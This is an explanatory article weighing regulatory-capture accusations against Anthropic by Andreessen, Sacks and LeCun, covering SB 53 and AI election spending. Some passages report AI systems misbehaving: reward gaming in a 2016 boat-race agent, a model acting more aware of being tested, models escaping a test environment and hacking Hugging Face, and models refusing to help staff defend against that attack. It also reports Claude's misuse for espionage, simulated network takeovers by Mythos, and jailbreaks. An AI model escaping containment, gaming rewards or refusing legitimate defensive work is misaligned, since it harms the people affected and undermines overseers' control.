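# Does Anthropic use its place at the AI frontier for regulatory capture? The accusations and the replies

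## What regulatory capture means, and Marc Andreessen's charge of 2023

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, an American artificial intelligence company, in 2021. It is a frontier lab, one of the few companies that train the most capable AI models. Its leaders, including chief executive Dario Amodei and co-founder Jack Clark, warn that such models could do catastrophic harm, and they ask governments for rules. Since 2023, some investors, officials and advocates of freely downloadable models have argued that the warnings are good for Anthropic's business, because the rules would cost it little and keep smaller competitors out. Critics usually call this regulatory capture.

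### Capture, costly rules and lobbying

The theory behind the charge dates from 1971, when the Chicago economist George Stigler attacked the belief that governments regulate industries to protect the public. He wrote in *The theory of economic regulation* that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. Readers now identify the article with the idea of "regulatory capture", but Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase there.

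Stigler argued that an industry with political power has reason to prefer control over entry to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it, while control over entry keeps them out. He proposed that every industry with enough political power "will seek to control entry". When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed in a single new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938. Economists use the term "barrier to entry" for a cost or legal requirement that established firms can bear and newcomers cannot.

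Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, use the term more strictly. They say capture occurs when regulation, in law or in application, turns "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and toward that of the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture must therefore give an account of the public interest that others could prove wrong, show that policy shifted away from it, and show that deliberate action by the industry plausibly caused a good part of the shift. Showing that the industry had a motive is not enough, and they quote the crime novelist P. D. James: "Every death was a suspicious death if one looked only at motive." Showing that the industry benefited is not enough either, since a useful rule may happen to benefit somebody.

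People who argue about AI use the word much more loosely, for at least three different things.

In one sense, regulatory capture means that an agency comes to serve the firms it regulates. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him to leave the young Interstate Commerce Commission alone. Olney wrote that the commission would satisfy "the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads" while supervising them almost in name only, and that with age it would adopt the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss object that it proves only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected.

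A rule that raises rivals' costs is different from regulatory capture, because it doesn't require a friendly agency. Stigler's example is trucking in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. Few rules are that blatant, and a rule that burdens small firms more than large ones can still do good. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) cites the economist Sam Peltzman's example of drug approval, where established companies can pay for proof that a medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can.

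A company that asks a legislature for a law or pays for campaign advertisements is lobbying, which is not in itself regulatory capture. Whether it leads to capture depends on what the company gets and whether the public loses as a result.

### Why Anthropic builds what it warns about

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that AI might change the world as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions did, "but we aren't confident it will go well". The company calls its decision to build AI anyway a calculated bet. It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is "better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety.

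A commenter on the forum Hacker News, kouteiheika, quoted that passage to attack it. The commenter wrote that the real risk was the rich and powerful monopolizing the technology and keeping it "behind closed doors".

The criticism is understandable because Anthropic's bet can work only if the company stays at the frontier, which takes enormous sums from investors and customers who expect something in return. Some critics within the AI safety movement think this pressure would push any lab toward profit, whatever its founders wanted. The bet also divides developers into careful and careless ones and puts Anthropic among the careful. If lawmakers adopt that division, Anthropic's existing practice becomes the legal standard and its competitors have to pay to meet it. A sincere safety lab and a shrewd monopolist would both race to the frontier, warn about the danger and ask for rules, so one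 can't tell from Anthropic's stated reason which of the two it is.

### Andreessen's argument

Marc Andreessen co-founded the early web browser company Netscape and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI startups. He is an accelerationist, someone who wants AI built and spread as fast as possible with few AI-specific rules. His June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) gave the capture charge a form that others have used since.

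Andreessen begins by arguing that important new technologies set off moral panics, which can inflate a legitimate concern until nobody can deal with it sensibly. He writes that AI was going through such a panic, and that people were already using the panic to demand laws.

Andreessen sorts these people into "Baptists" and "bootleggers". The economist Bruce Yandle introduced the pair in 1983 to explain bans on Sunday alcohol sales in the American South. Baptists wanted the bans on principle, and bootleggers liked them because they removed legal competition on Sundays. The two groups never had to meet or conspire. Andreessen, who does not mention Yandle, moves the story to national Prohibition in the 1920s. His Baptists of AI sincerely believe in the danger ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"). His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation produced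 "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from startups and open-source competition. He suspects some Baptists of being bootleggers too, namely the researchers and activists whose salaries or grants depend on alarm about AI.

Andreessen argues that the alliance is dangerous because the bootleggers win. In his account, the Baptists are naive and the bootleggers are cynical operators, so the bootleggers get the law they wanted. As proof, he cites what happened after the financial crisis of 2008, when reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail". Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 in the reformers' name, but the big banks co-opted it and are now much larger. Andreessen writes that this happens "even when the Baptists are right", and that it was happening again with AI.

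Andreessen grants that attacking people's motives is not enough, and he addresses five feared risks. He calls the idea that AI might kill everyone a category error, arguing that AI is mathematics and code, that it has no goals, and that those who fear it offer no testable hypothesis. He also rejects the fears that AI will ruin society, end employment or cause crippling inequality. He accepts only the fifth risk, that AI will help bad people do bad things, and he thinks existing criminal law and the defensive use of AI are enough to address it.

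Andreessen proposes that big AI companies should build "as fast and aggressively as they can", without any government protection from competition. Startups should do the same, with neither obstacles nor aid from government, and open-source AI should face no regulatory barriers. He also wants governments to work with the private sector on defenses and to make sure that the United States and its allies, not China, lead the field.

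A month later, Andreessen made the commercial point more bluntly on a podcast. "Big companies basically want a government-protected cartel," he said (Confino, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'*). He said that to be in the AI business, a firm would need fleets of lawyers, former officials on its payroll and the patience for endless compliance checklists.

The essay does not name the companies it accuses, and it does not mention Anthropic. A spokesperson for Andreessen Horowitz declined to give Confino any examples. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, also from the summer of 2023, Andreessen said that his firm is a registered investment adviser and that he avoids bringing up specific companies if he can. To readers at the time, an obvious candidate was OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, had testified before Congress in May. Anthropic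 also fitted the description, but it was David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, who accused it by name in October 2025.

### Where the argument holds

Andreessen's argument is weakest on a point he concedes himself. Bootleggers prosper even when the Baptists are right, so finding a bootlegger doesn't show whether the danger is real. A company that sells smoke detectors profits from fire codes, but fires are still dangerous. The case against AI rules therefore rests on his dismissal of the risks, which is thinly argued. Ben Thompson, who conducted the Stratechery interview, turned the demand for a testable hypothesis back on him by asking what would change his mind. Andreessen answered that he would worry if an AI woke up and began doing devious things, such as hiring a hitman to kill him. That test would give a result only after the harm had begun.

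Banking is a better example for Andreessen. Peltzman also thinks that the financial and administrative costs of Dodd-Frank drove many smaller banks out of business, which could have happened without anyone planning it. But the growth of the big banks does not show that they wrote the law. Part of that growth came before the Act, in the rescue mergers of 2008, when JPMorgan took over Bear Stearns and Wells Fargo agreed to buy Wachovia. Carpenter and Moss warn against inferring who designed a rule from who gained by it. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new system, from weak capture, where industry influence weakens a rule that still does more good than harm. Andreessen would need to show strong capture to justify having no rules, but he never compares banking under Dodd-Frank with what it would have been without the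 Act.

Stigler's own evidence doesn't fit well with the prediction that regulation always favors the largest firms. When the US government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas worth 11.4 percent of the oil they processed daily, and the largest received only 3.8 percent. He thought legislatures tend to favor small firms, at least in industries that have many of them. An AI law could also favor small firms by exempting those below a certain size, in which case the cartel would have to form in some other way.

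Andreessen's argument from motive also applies to him. His firm owns stakes in AI startups that would have to comply with any general AI law. In 2023 he sat on the board of Meta, which was releasing its models for anyone to download, and he was asking for a complete exemption for open source. The writer Alan Jacobs noted in the margins of Andreessen's essay that "the more AI succeeds the more *he* gets paid". Thompson had told Andreessen at the start of their interview that he was wary of venture capitalists because they tend to talk up their own investments. Andreessen laughed and said that other guests were of course "pure as the driven snow".

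An investor in startups would be suited by what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened or removed against the public interest. One way to do this is preemption, in which a federal law or ruling overrides state laws on the same matter. The same standard of proof applies here, and neither an investor's interest in having no rules nor Anthropic's interest in having them shows whether the rules are good or bad.

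### The money on both sides

Both camps have since gone into electoral politics, mostly through super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future is the largest on the industry's side. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) listed OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz as backers and described the aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traced the spending through federal records. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which relays Sledge's findings, reported that much of the network's money came from an OpenAI executive or investors in OpenAI. Three years after Andreessen warned of big AI companies that wanted a cartel, his firm was funding the same campaign as people from the biggest of them. Both wanted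 fewer state rules, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every large lab wants regulation to keep out competitors.

Public First, a network on the other side, supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First's advocacy group, Public First Action. In July, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that Amodei had also given $1 million of his own money to a pro-regulation super PAC. By October, the safety side was putting large sums into political races, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz also employ federal lobbyists.

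The two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, by Sledge's count. Of this, $21.3 million went into the congressional race of Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state AI bill. Bores lost in June and said afterward that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Leading the Future then grew more cautious. By October 26 it had put only $7.4 million into general election races while holding $34 million in cash. It had also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group says breaks federal disclosure rules.

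*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts combined spending by crypto and AI super PACs at $250 million, including $170 million by crypto, which leaves about $80 million for AI.

The AI industry's side did badly in November. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost, including the one in South Carolina who was their biggest general election bet. Public First, which is not a neutral judge, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Democrats won Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) partly credits voters' anger over data centers, but *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) argues that AI decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures. *US Midterms Favor Candidates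 Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, though more of them named corruption or the cost of living. Hiscott and Hendrycks write for the Center for AI Safety, which has its own stake in the outcome, but they too call AI's effect on the congressional races unclear.

Neither side's spending amounts to capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. It shows intent and action, but not that any policy moved away from the public interest because of it. To find such a policy, we have to read the proposals themselves.

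### Four questions for each proposal

Many AI bills apply only above a compute threshold, an amount of training computation measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or above a certain revenue. If the threshold is well above what startups can reach, the rule cannot keep them out of the market, at least until costs fall or somebody lowers the threshold.

The small banks and drug companies that Peltzman described suffered under rules that applied to everyone. A fixed expense such as an audit is the smallest burden for the largest firm. Some costs fall on people who never train a model, such as those who download one and adapt it.

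Regulatory capture depends partly on who controls the regulator or evaluator. Olney expected the commission regulating the railroads to come to favor them. An AI evaluator could likewise come to favor the labs if it depended on them for staff, funding or access to their models.

It also matters whether the proposal would bind the company making it. A company that asks for duties it would find expensive or unwelcome is not acting like a bootlegger. If it asks for rules that require only what it already does, it gives up very little, while its competitors may have to change a lot to comply.

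## David Sacks's accusation of October 2025 and Anthropic's answer

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, gave a talk at an AI conference in Berkeley in the autumn of 2025. On October 13 he published it in his newsletter as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, attacked it on X the next day.

### Clark's essay

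Clark begins with a childhood memory of seeing shapes in a dark bedroom, then switching on the light and finding a pile of clothes or a lampshade. With AI, he writes, we turn on the light and find real creatures, while some people spend "tremendous amounts of money" to convince us that we are looking at clothes on a chair. He calls AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

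Apart from its imagery, Clark's argument is fairly ordinary. He had watched AI improve for a decade as developers used more computing power, and he saw no technical obstacle ahead. He argues that developers grow these systems more than they design them, so nobody fully understands the result. His early example is a program that he and Dario Amodei wrote about at OpenAI in 2016. It was supposed to win a boat race in a video game, but it learned to circle through a high-score barrel, setting its boat on fire each time, and never finished the race. His recent example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released the month before. In tests, it acted as though it knew what it was more often than earlier models did. Clark adds that AI already writes some of the code used to build its successors.

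He says in a preface that his argument does not depend on whether a model is really self-aware. The essay itself is less careful, and at one point he writes that he is "sure it is coming to life". A reader who suspected Anthropic of frightening people for profit could find many passages in it to quote.

His requests are milder than his language. He wants AI companies to spend less time persuading people of particular dangers and more time listening to labor groups, religious leaders and the public. He also wants the public to make demands of the companies. "Force us to share economic data," he writes to those who worry about jobs, and he says much the same about mental health, child safety and models that pursue the wrong goals. He expects a crisis and wants transparency rules in place before it comes. He does not ask for licenses or for limits on who may train a model. However, his remark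 that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things" does fit the accusation.

### Sacks's posts

In his reply of October 14, 2025, Sacks wrote that "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

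Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the Trump administration's "AI and crypto czar", a part-time post he held as a special government employee. According to Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*, he and his firm, Craft Ventures, said they had sold much of their AI and crypto holdings. But in July 2025 Craft invested in Vultron, a startup that makes AI tools for federal contractors, and Vultron's press release mentioned Sacks's White House job. By August 2026 he had left the post, and Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* described him as still at odds with Anthropic.

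Sacks's later posts were more partisan. In one, quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, he said Anthropic's real agenda was to "backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states like California". When Bloomberg suggested that the administration was targeting the company, he denied it and pointed out that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025), he said Anthropic had chosen to present itself as "a foe of the Trump administration". Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, joined in, accusing an "AI safety industrial complex" of using its influence in California to make law for the whole country.

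### The replies

Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack "perplexing". The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* quotes him as saying that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas and held "a slightly different view" in some. He said that the company had backed a California law only because Congress was slow, and that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups would help everyone. He compared such rules to the labels on food and medicine.

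Anthropic and the administration did agree on some policies, but Clark understated their differences. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic had welcomed the administration's plans for data centers, energy permits and federal use of AI, and had also called for strict export controls and transparency standards. Amodei had supported Kamala Harris for president and stayed away from a White House dinner for technology executives in September. Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* adds that Anthropic had reportedly refused to let federal law enforcement use its models for domestic surveillance.

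On October 20, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys". Hoffman is a large donor to the Democrats, and by his own account his venture firm, Greylock, has invested in Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Sacks replied that Hoffman was the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump", and that his praise told people all they needed to know.

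Amodei answered the next day, without naming Sacks, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). Much of it is about loyalty. He lists a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Department of War, an offer of Claude to federal agencies for $1, the company's work on classified networks, and an energy summit he attended with Trump. He says Anthropic hires people from both parties, and he quotes Vice President JD Vance with approval. He answers the charge of "woke" AI by citing two outside studies, one by the conservative Manhattan Institute, in which Anthropic's models were no more biased than most others.

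His points about regulation matter more here:

- Anthropic opposed one provision of Trump's 2025 budget bill, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, because it would have blocked the states and put no federal rule in their place. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.
- The company prefers one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws, but it supported California's SB 53 because AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress.
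- SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic supported the exemption and had proposed an early version of it.
- Tens of thousands of startups use Anthropic's products, so "damaging that ecosystem makes no sense for us".
- The danger to America's lead over China comes from selling China advanced chips. A single state law for the largest companies is a minor matter by comparison.

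The point about startups is weaker than it looks, because most of Anthropic's startup customers build products on top of Claude. A barrier to entry would keep out the few startups that might train a rival to Claude, and Anthropic would still have all its customers if every one of those were shut out.

Scott Wiener, the San Francisco state senator who wrote SB 53, defended the law itself, telling a conference in Washington in February 2026 that it would make a good national standard. He called Trump's earlier executive order to discourage state AI regulation "outrageous", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

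### Was Anthropic "principally responsible"?

Sacks's two sentences make one claim about motive, which nobody outside the company can test directly, and two about events. The first claim about events is that Anthropic was mainly responsible for the "frenzy" of state laws.

Anthropic offered to support SB 1047, a stricter bill that Wiener introduced in 2024, if lawmakers amended it, though Gizmodo says that the company opposed the bill. In a letter on July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it "does not support SB 1047 in its current form." It wanted lawmakers to drop a planned new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and to let each company write its own safety plan. The state would punish dishonesty about the plan but judge its contents only after a catastrophe. If a poor plan had contributed to the catastrophe, the developer would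 share liability.

Lawmakers accepted many of the changes. On August 21 Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that "we are not certain of this". In this second letter (Anthropic, 2024), he still objected to parts of the bill, including its rules on audits and the attorney general's power to seek injunctions before any harm occurred. Newsom vetoed the bill. Anthropic had first refused to support the bill unless it was changed and then given it lukewarm approval, and both times it asked for less regulation than the bill's author wanted.

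Wiener tried again in January 2025 with SB 53. Its sponsors were three advocacy groups, Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The bill was meant to carry out the recommendations of a group of experts Newsom had convened after his veto. Anthropic endorsed it on September 8, months after the state senate had passed it by 37 votes to 0 and three weeks before Newsom signed it. No other major lab supported it before its final passage.

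However, Anthropic had more influence on SB 53 than the date of its endorsement suggests. The law looks much like the one Anthropic had described in its July 2024 letter. It creates no new regulator, and it lets each company write its own safety framework and then holds the company to it. SB 1047 gave companies 72 hours to report a safety incident; Anthropic asked for 15 days, which is what SB 53 allows. SB 53 also leaves contractors out of its whistleblower rules, as Anthropic had requested. These similarities don't prove that the letter shaped the bill, since other companies also wanted a lighter one and SB 53 omits the liability for catastrophes that Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. That liability was the part most likely to cost Anthropic money.

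The committee also lists the concessions lawmakers made to the bill's opponents, who were mostly business associations. Lawmakers removed mandatory independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made reports on the internal use of models confidential. All three changes ease the burden on the largest labs. If there was industry capture in Sacramento, it looks like weak capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, whereas Sacks alleged that Anthropic had built up rules to crush small firms.

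Most state AI laws don't concern frontier models. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) counts more than a dozen AI laws enacted in California in 2025, including SB 53. ZwillGen (2025), a law firm, lists companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions among the subjects of other state bills. The bill most similar to SB 53 was New York's RAISE Act, sponsored by Alex Bores, which later drew heavy election spending. It was awaiting the governor's signature when Sacks posted.

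Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium is better evidence of its responsibility, because the moratorium would have stopped all these laws at once. Amodei publicly campaigned against it, calling it "too blunt". The company spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, nearly three times what it spent the quarter before. But many other organizations also opposed the moratorium, and a vote of 99 to 1 is hard to credit to any one of them. Anthropic helped shape one important law and helped keep the states free to pass others, but this is much less than being "principally responsible".

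### What SB 53 asks of a startup and of a frontier lab

Sacks's other testable claim is that the laws were damaging startups. SB 53 cannot have been damaging them when he wrote, because it took effect on January 1, 2026. Whether it could damage them later depends on two thresholds. A "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations of computing power. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The duties below come from the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an archive of AI laws.

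| Duty | Below 10^26 operations | Above 10^26, revenue of $500 million or less | Above 10^26, revenue over $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | No | No | Yes, with a review every year |
| Publish a report with each new frontier model | No | Basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions | Also summaries of risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators |
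| Report critical safety incidents to the state | No | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | The same |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | No | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule |
| Protect whistleblowers who work on safety | No | Yes | Yes, with an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalty | None | None in this law | Up to $1 million per violation |

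A startup with ten employees that sells a legal research tool built on Claude has no obligations under SB 53, because it hasn't trained a model. On a plain reading, the same is true if it downloads and adapts someone else's model, because a frontier developer must have used, or intend to use, the 10^26 operations itself.

SB 53 does place some duties on a startup that has enough money to train a frontier model but not much revenue yet. The startup must publish a short report with each frontier model, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. Amodei was therefore not quite right when he wrote that the law exempts any company with revenue below $500 million and so applies only to the very largest. But the duties are light for a company that can afford the training. SB 1047 had paired the same compute threshold with a training cost of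 more than $100 million, and a company that spends on that scale can easily afford to publish a web page giving a model's release date and intended uses.

A frontier lab must also define which capabilities would be dangerous, test for them, explain how it protects its models from theft and how it would respond to an incident, and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to its framework. Anthropic released its compliance plan on December 19, 2025, and was the first major lab to do so, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control over a model.

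Little of this was new for Anthropic. In its endorsement, Anthropic (2025) wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". The penalties are also small relative to Anthropic's revenue, which Amodei put at a rate of $7 billion a year, or $1 million about every 75 minutes. Anthropic said it wanted the law because competition might otherwise tempt labs to cut back on safety and disclosure. The law would therefore give it an advantage over careless rivals, but those rivals are other very large companies.

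State laws may well burden startups in other ways. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, notes that SB 53 was unusual in regulating the developers of models instead of the businesses that use them. A small company that screens job applicants or runs a chatbot has far more to fear from laws on those activities than from SB 53, and there is little sign that Anthropic was behind those laws.

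### Sacks's better argument

Sacks's warning that state regulation will produce a "patchwork" is a stronger argument than the one in his post. A patchwork can be expensive even if every state's law exempts small firms. If twenty states each passed their own version of SB 53, one might define a frontier model by computing power, another by training cost, and a third might count the revenue of affiliates differently. A startup would have to pay a lawyer to learn that it is exempt from all twenty, and pay again when a legislature amends its law, while a frontier lab already employs lawyers who can do this work.

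Anthropic says it would also prefer a single federal standard, but it disagrees with Sacks about what should happen until Congress passes one. Sacks wanted to stop the states first. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) described his approach to AI companies as "let them cook", and the moratorium would have held the states back for ten years whether or not Congress acted. Krishnan's complaint is in tension with the patchwork argument, because if California does end up making law for the entire country, companies will have one set of rules to follow. SB 53 also limits the patchwork a little. It overrides new local rules on the same subject within California, and it allows the state to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports.

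The other danger for startups is that an exemption can shrink. SB 53 includes a finding that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". State officials must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to change the law's definitions. "I don't think we should ever say, 'OK, we did this. We're done,'" Wiener said, according to Route Fifty's *California senator dings 'ham handed' approach to AI preemption* (2026).

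Anthropic's position has moved in the direction Sacks would predict. In July 2024 it asked that a state agency be able to raise the compute threshold, so that the law would cover fewer models over time. In September 2025 it called the same threshold "an acceptable starting point", worried that powerful models might fall below it, and said that regulators should be able to update the rules. The change is defensible because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computing power, but a startup that trains its own models would still be right to notice it.

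For now the law gives such a startup some protection. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general change who counted as a covered developer, but lawmakers removed that power. The annual recommendations go to the legislature, which would have to pass another bill to lower either threshold.

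## Yann LeCun and the dispute over open-weights models

Yann LeCun, one of the best-known researchers in AI, accuses Anthropic of trying to outlaw open-weights models. Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of such a model and run or modify it, and the developer cannot recall it. A business that runs one on its own machines doesn't pay Anthropic for Claude, so Anthropic would gain if governments restricted these models.

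### LeCun's argument and his interests

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. Forlini notes in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026) that LeCun is the only one of the three who is not deeply worried about where AI leads.

In October 2023, LeCun wrote on X that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". Tangermann reports in *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It* that LeCun thought a few companies controlling AI was a far bigger threat than AI running amok.

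LeCun explained why in a speech at the United Nations in June 2026, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026). He argued that people increasingly learn through AI assistants, none of which is free of bias, and that minority languages, local cultures and democracy are in danger if a handful of American and Chinese companies own them all. Most countries can't afford to train a good model from scratch, he said, but they could adapt an open one. He said that claims about cyberattacks and recipes for bioweapons were "very widely overstated", and he compared limits on access to AI with limits on the printing press in the 15th century, calling this "medieval obscurantism".

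The same month, at the VivaTech trade fair in Paris, he said that companies like Anthropic were "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal", according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*.

Much of LeCun's argument could be true even if AI is dangerous. Relying on a few closed assistants might be bad for democracy, and a freely downloadable model might also help somebody make a virus. LeCun would then have to weigh one harm against the other. He avoids this by denying that the second harm is serious, so his case depends heavily on being right about the risks.

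He also has money at stake. Until the end of 2025 he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which gave away its Llama models, and he had argued hard inside the company for releasing Llama 2. He then founded AMI Labs, which raised about €1 billion, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). The company builds "world models", which predict the consequences of actions, and LeCun expects them to succeed where language models like Claude fall short. His investors would therefore gain if the public came to think language models were overrated, and light rules on open release would benefit a company committed to open source.

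### The cyberattack report of November 2025

On November 13, 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out a large espionage campaign with little human involvement, until the company stepped in. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, called for tougher regulation. LeCun told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." He accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that regulation would wipe out open-source models.

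The Stack collected complaints about the report from security professionals. Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that help defenders recognize an attacker, so outsiders could verify very little of the report. Some also thought the attackers had merely automated familiar tools. These are good reasons to doubt how new the attack was, but they don't show that Anthropic made it up. A month earlier, OpenAI and the security firm Volexity had reported that hackers with suspected links to China were using AI, and Volexity had included the technical details.

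The report is also odd evidence against open models, because the attackers used a closed one. From the report alone, a senator would have had more reason to regulate Anthropic than Meta. But it did help Anthropic's side of the argument that the company could see the misuse and cut it off, since the developer of a downloaded model could have done neither.

### Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find serious flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and gave access only to selected organizations. Two days later, in a reply to the AI security company Aisle that NewsX reproduced, LeCun wrote, "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion." Aisle had claimed that smaller, cheaper models could do much of the same analysis, according to Telecomlive's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*.

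The British government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, called it a step up over earlier frontier models. The model solved 73 percent of the expert-level hacking exercises. It was also the first to complete a simulated 32-step takeover of a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But the simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.

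Later results were worse for LeCun. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and in February it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both beat the faster estimate, and that a newer version of Mythos completed every attack the institute had built.

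So the ability was real, and LeCun was wrong to attribute the alarm to self-delusion. Aisle may still have been partly right, since looking for software flaws is only part of attacking a network. But LeCun's own account of AI should have made him more careful. In his UN speech he said that language models are smart in just two areas, coding and mathematics, and breaking into computers mostly involves working with code.

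On the separate question of whether open models make this danger worse, an incident in July gave LeCun's side its best example. OpenAI's newest models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. When its staff tried to fight back, models from OpenAI and Anthropic refused to help because of their safety guardrails. Weber and Renbarger (2026) recount in *High-Stakes Battle Over China Policy & Open Source AI* that the staff then turned to GLM, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about such incidents and blamed test environments that were "leaky and horribly designed". Poor design may well explain the escape, but it matters much more when the model being tested can hack.

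### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most advanced models. The order covered even the company's foreign staff, according to DW. Anthropic responded by disabling the models for everybody, according to a Reuters report quoted by West Coast Stat Views (2026). Officials were worried about jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety rules. Anthropic said the jailbreaks in question were minor and that rival models had the same weakness. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reported that the models stayed offline for nearly three weeks.

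Many critics thought that Anthropic had brought this on itself. LeCun accused Amodei of "ridiculous fearmongering" and said he was "reaping what he sowed", according to Digital Today. The publication also cites a Financial Times analysis of Anthropic's and OpenAI's public statements in 2026, including those of their chief executives. Anthropic used words about risk, regulation and safety about 5 times per 1,000 words, and OpenAI 0.6 times. The word "risk" appeared 336 times in Anthropic's statements and 30 times in OpenAI's.

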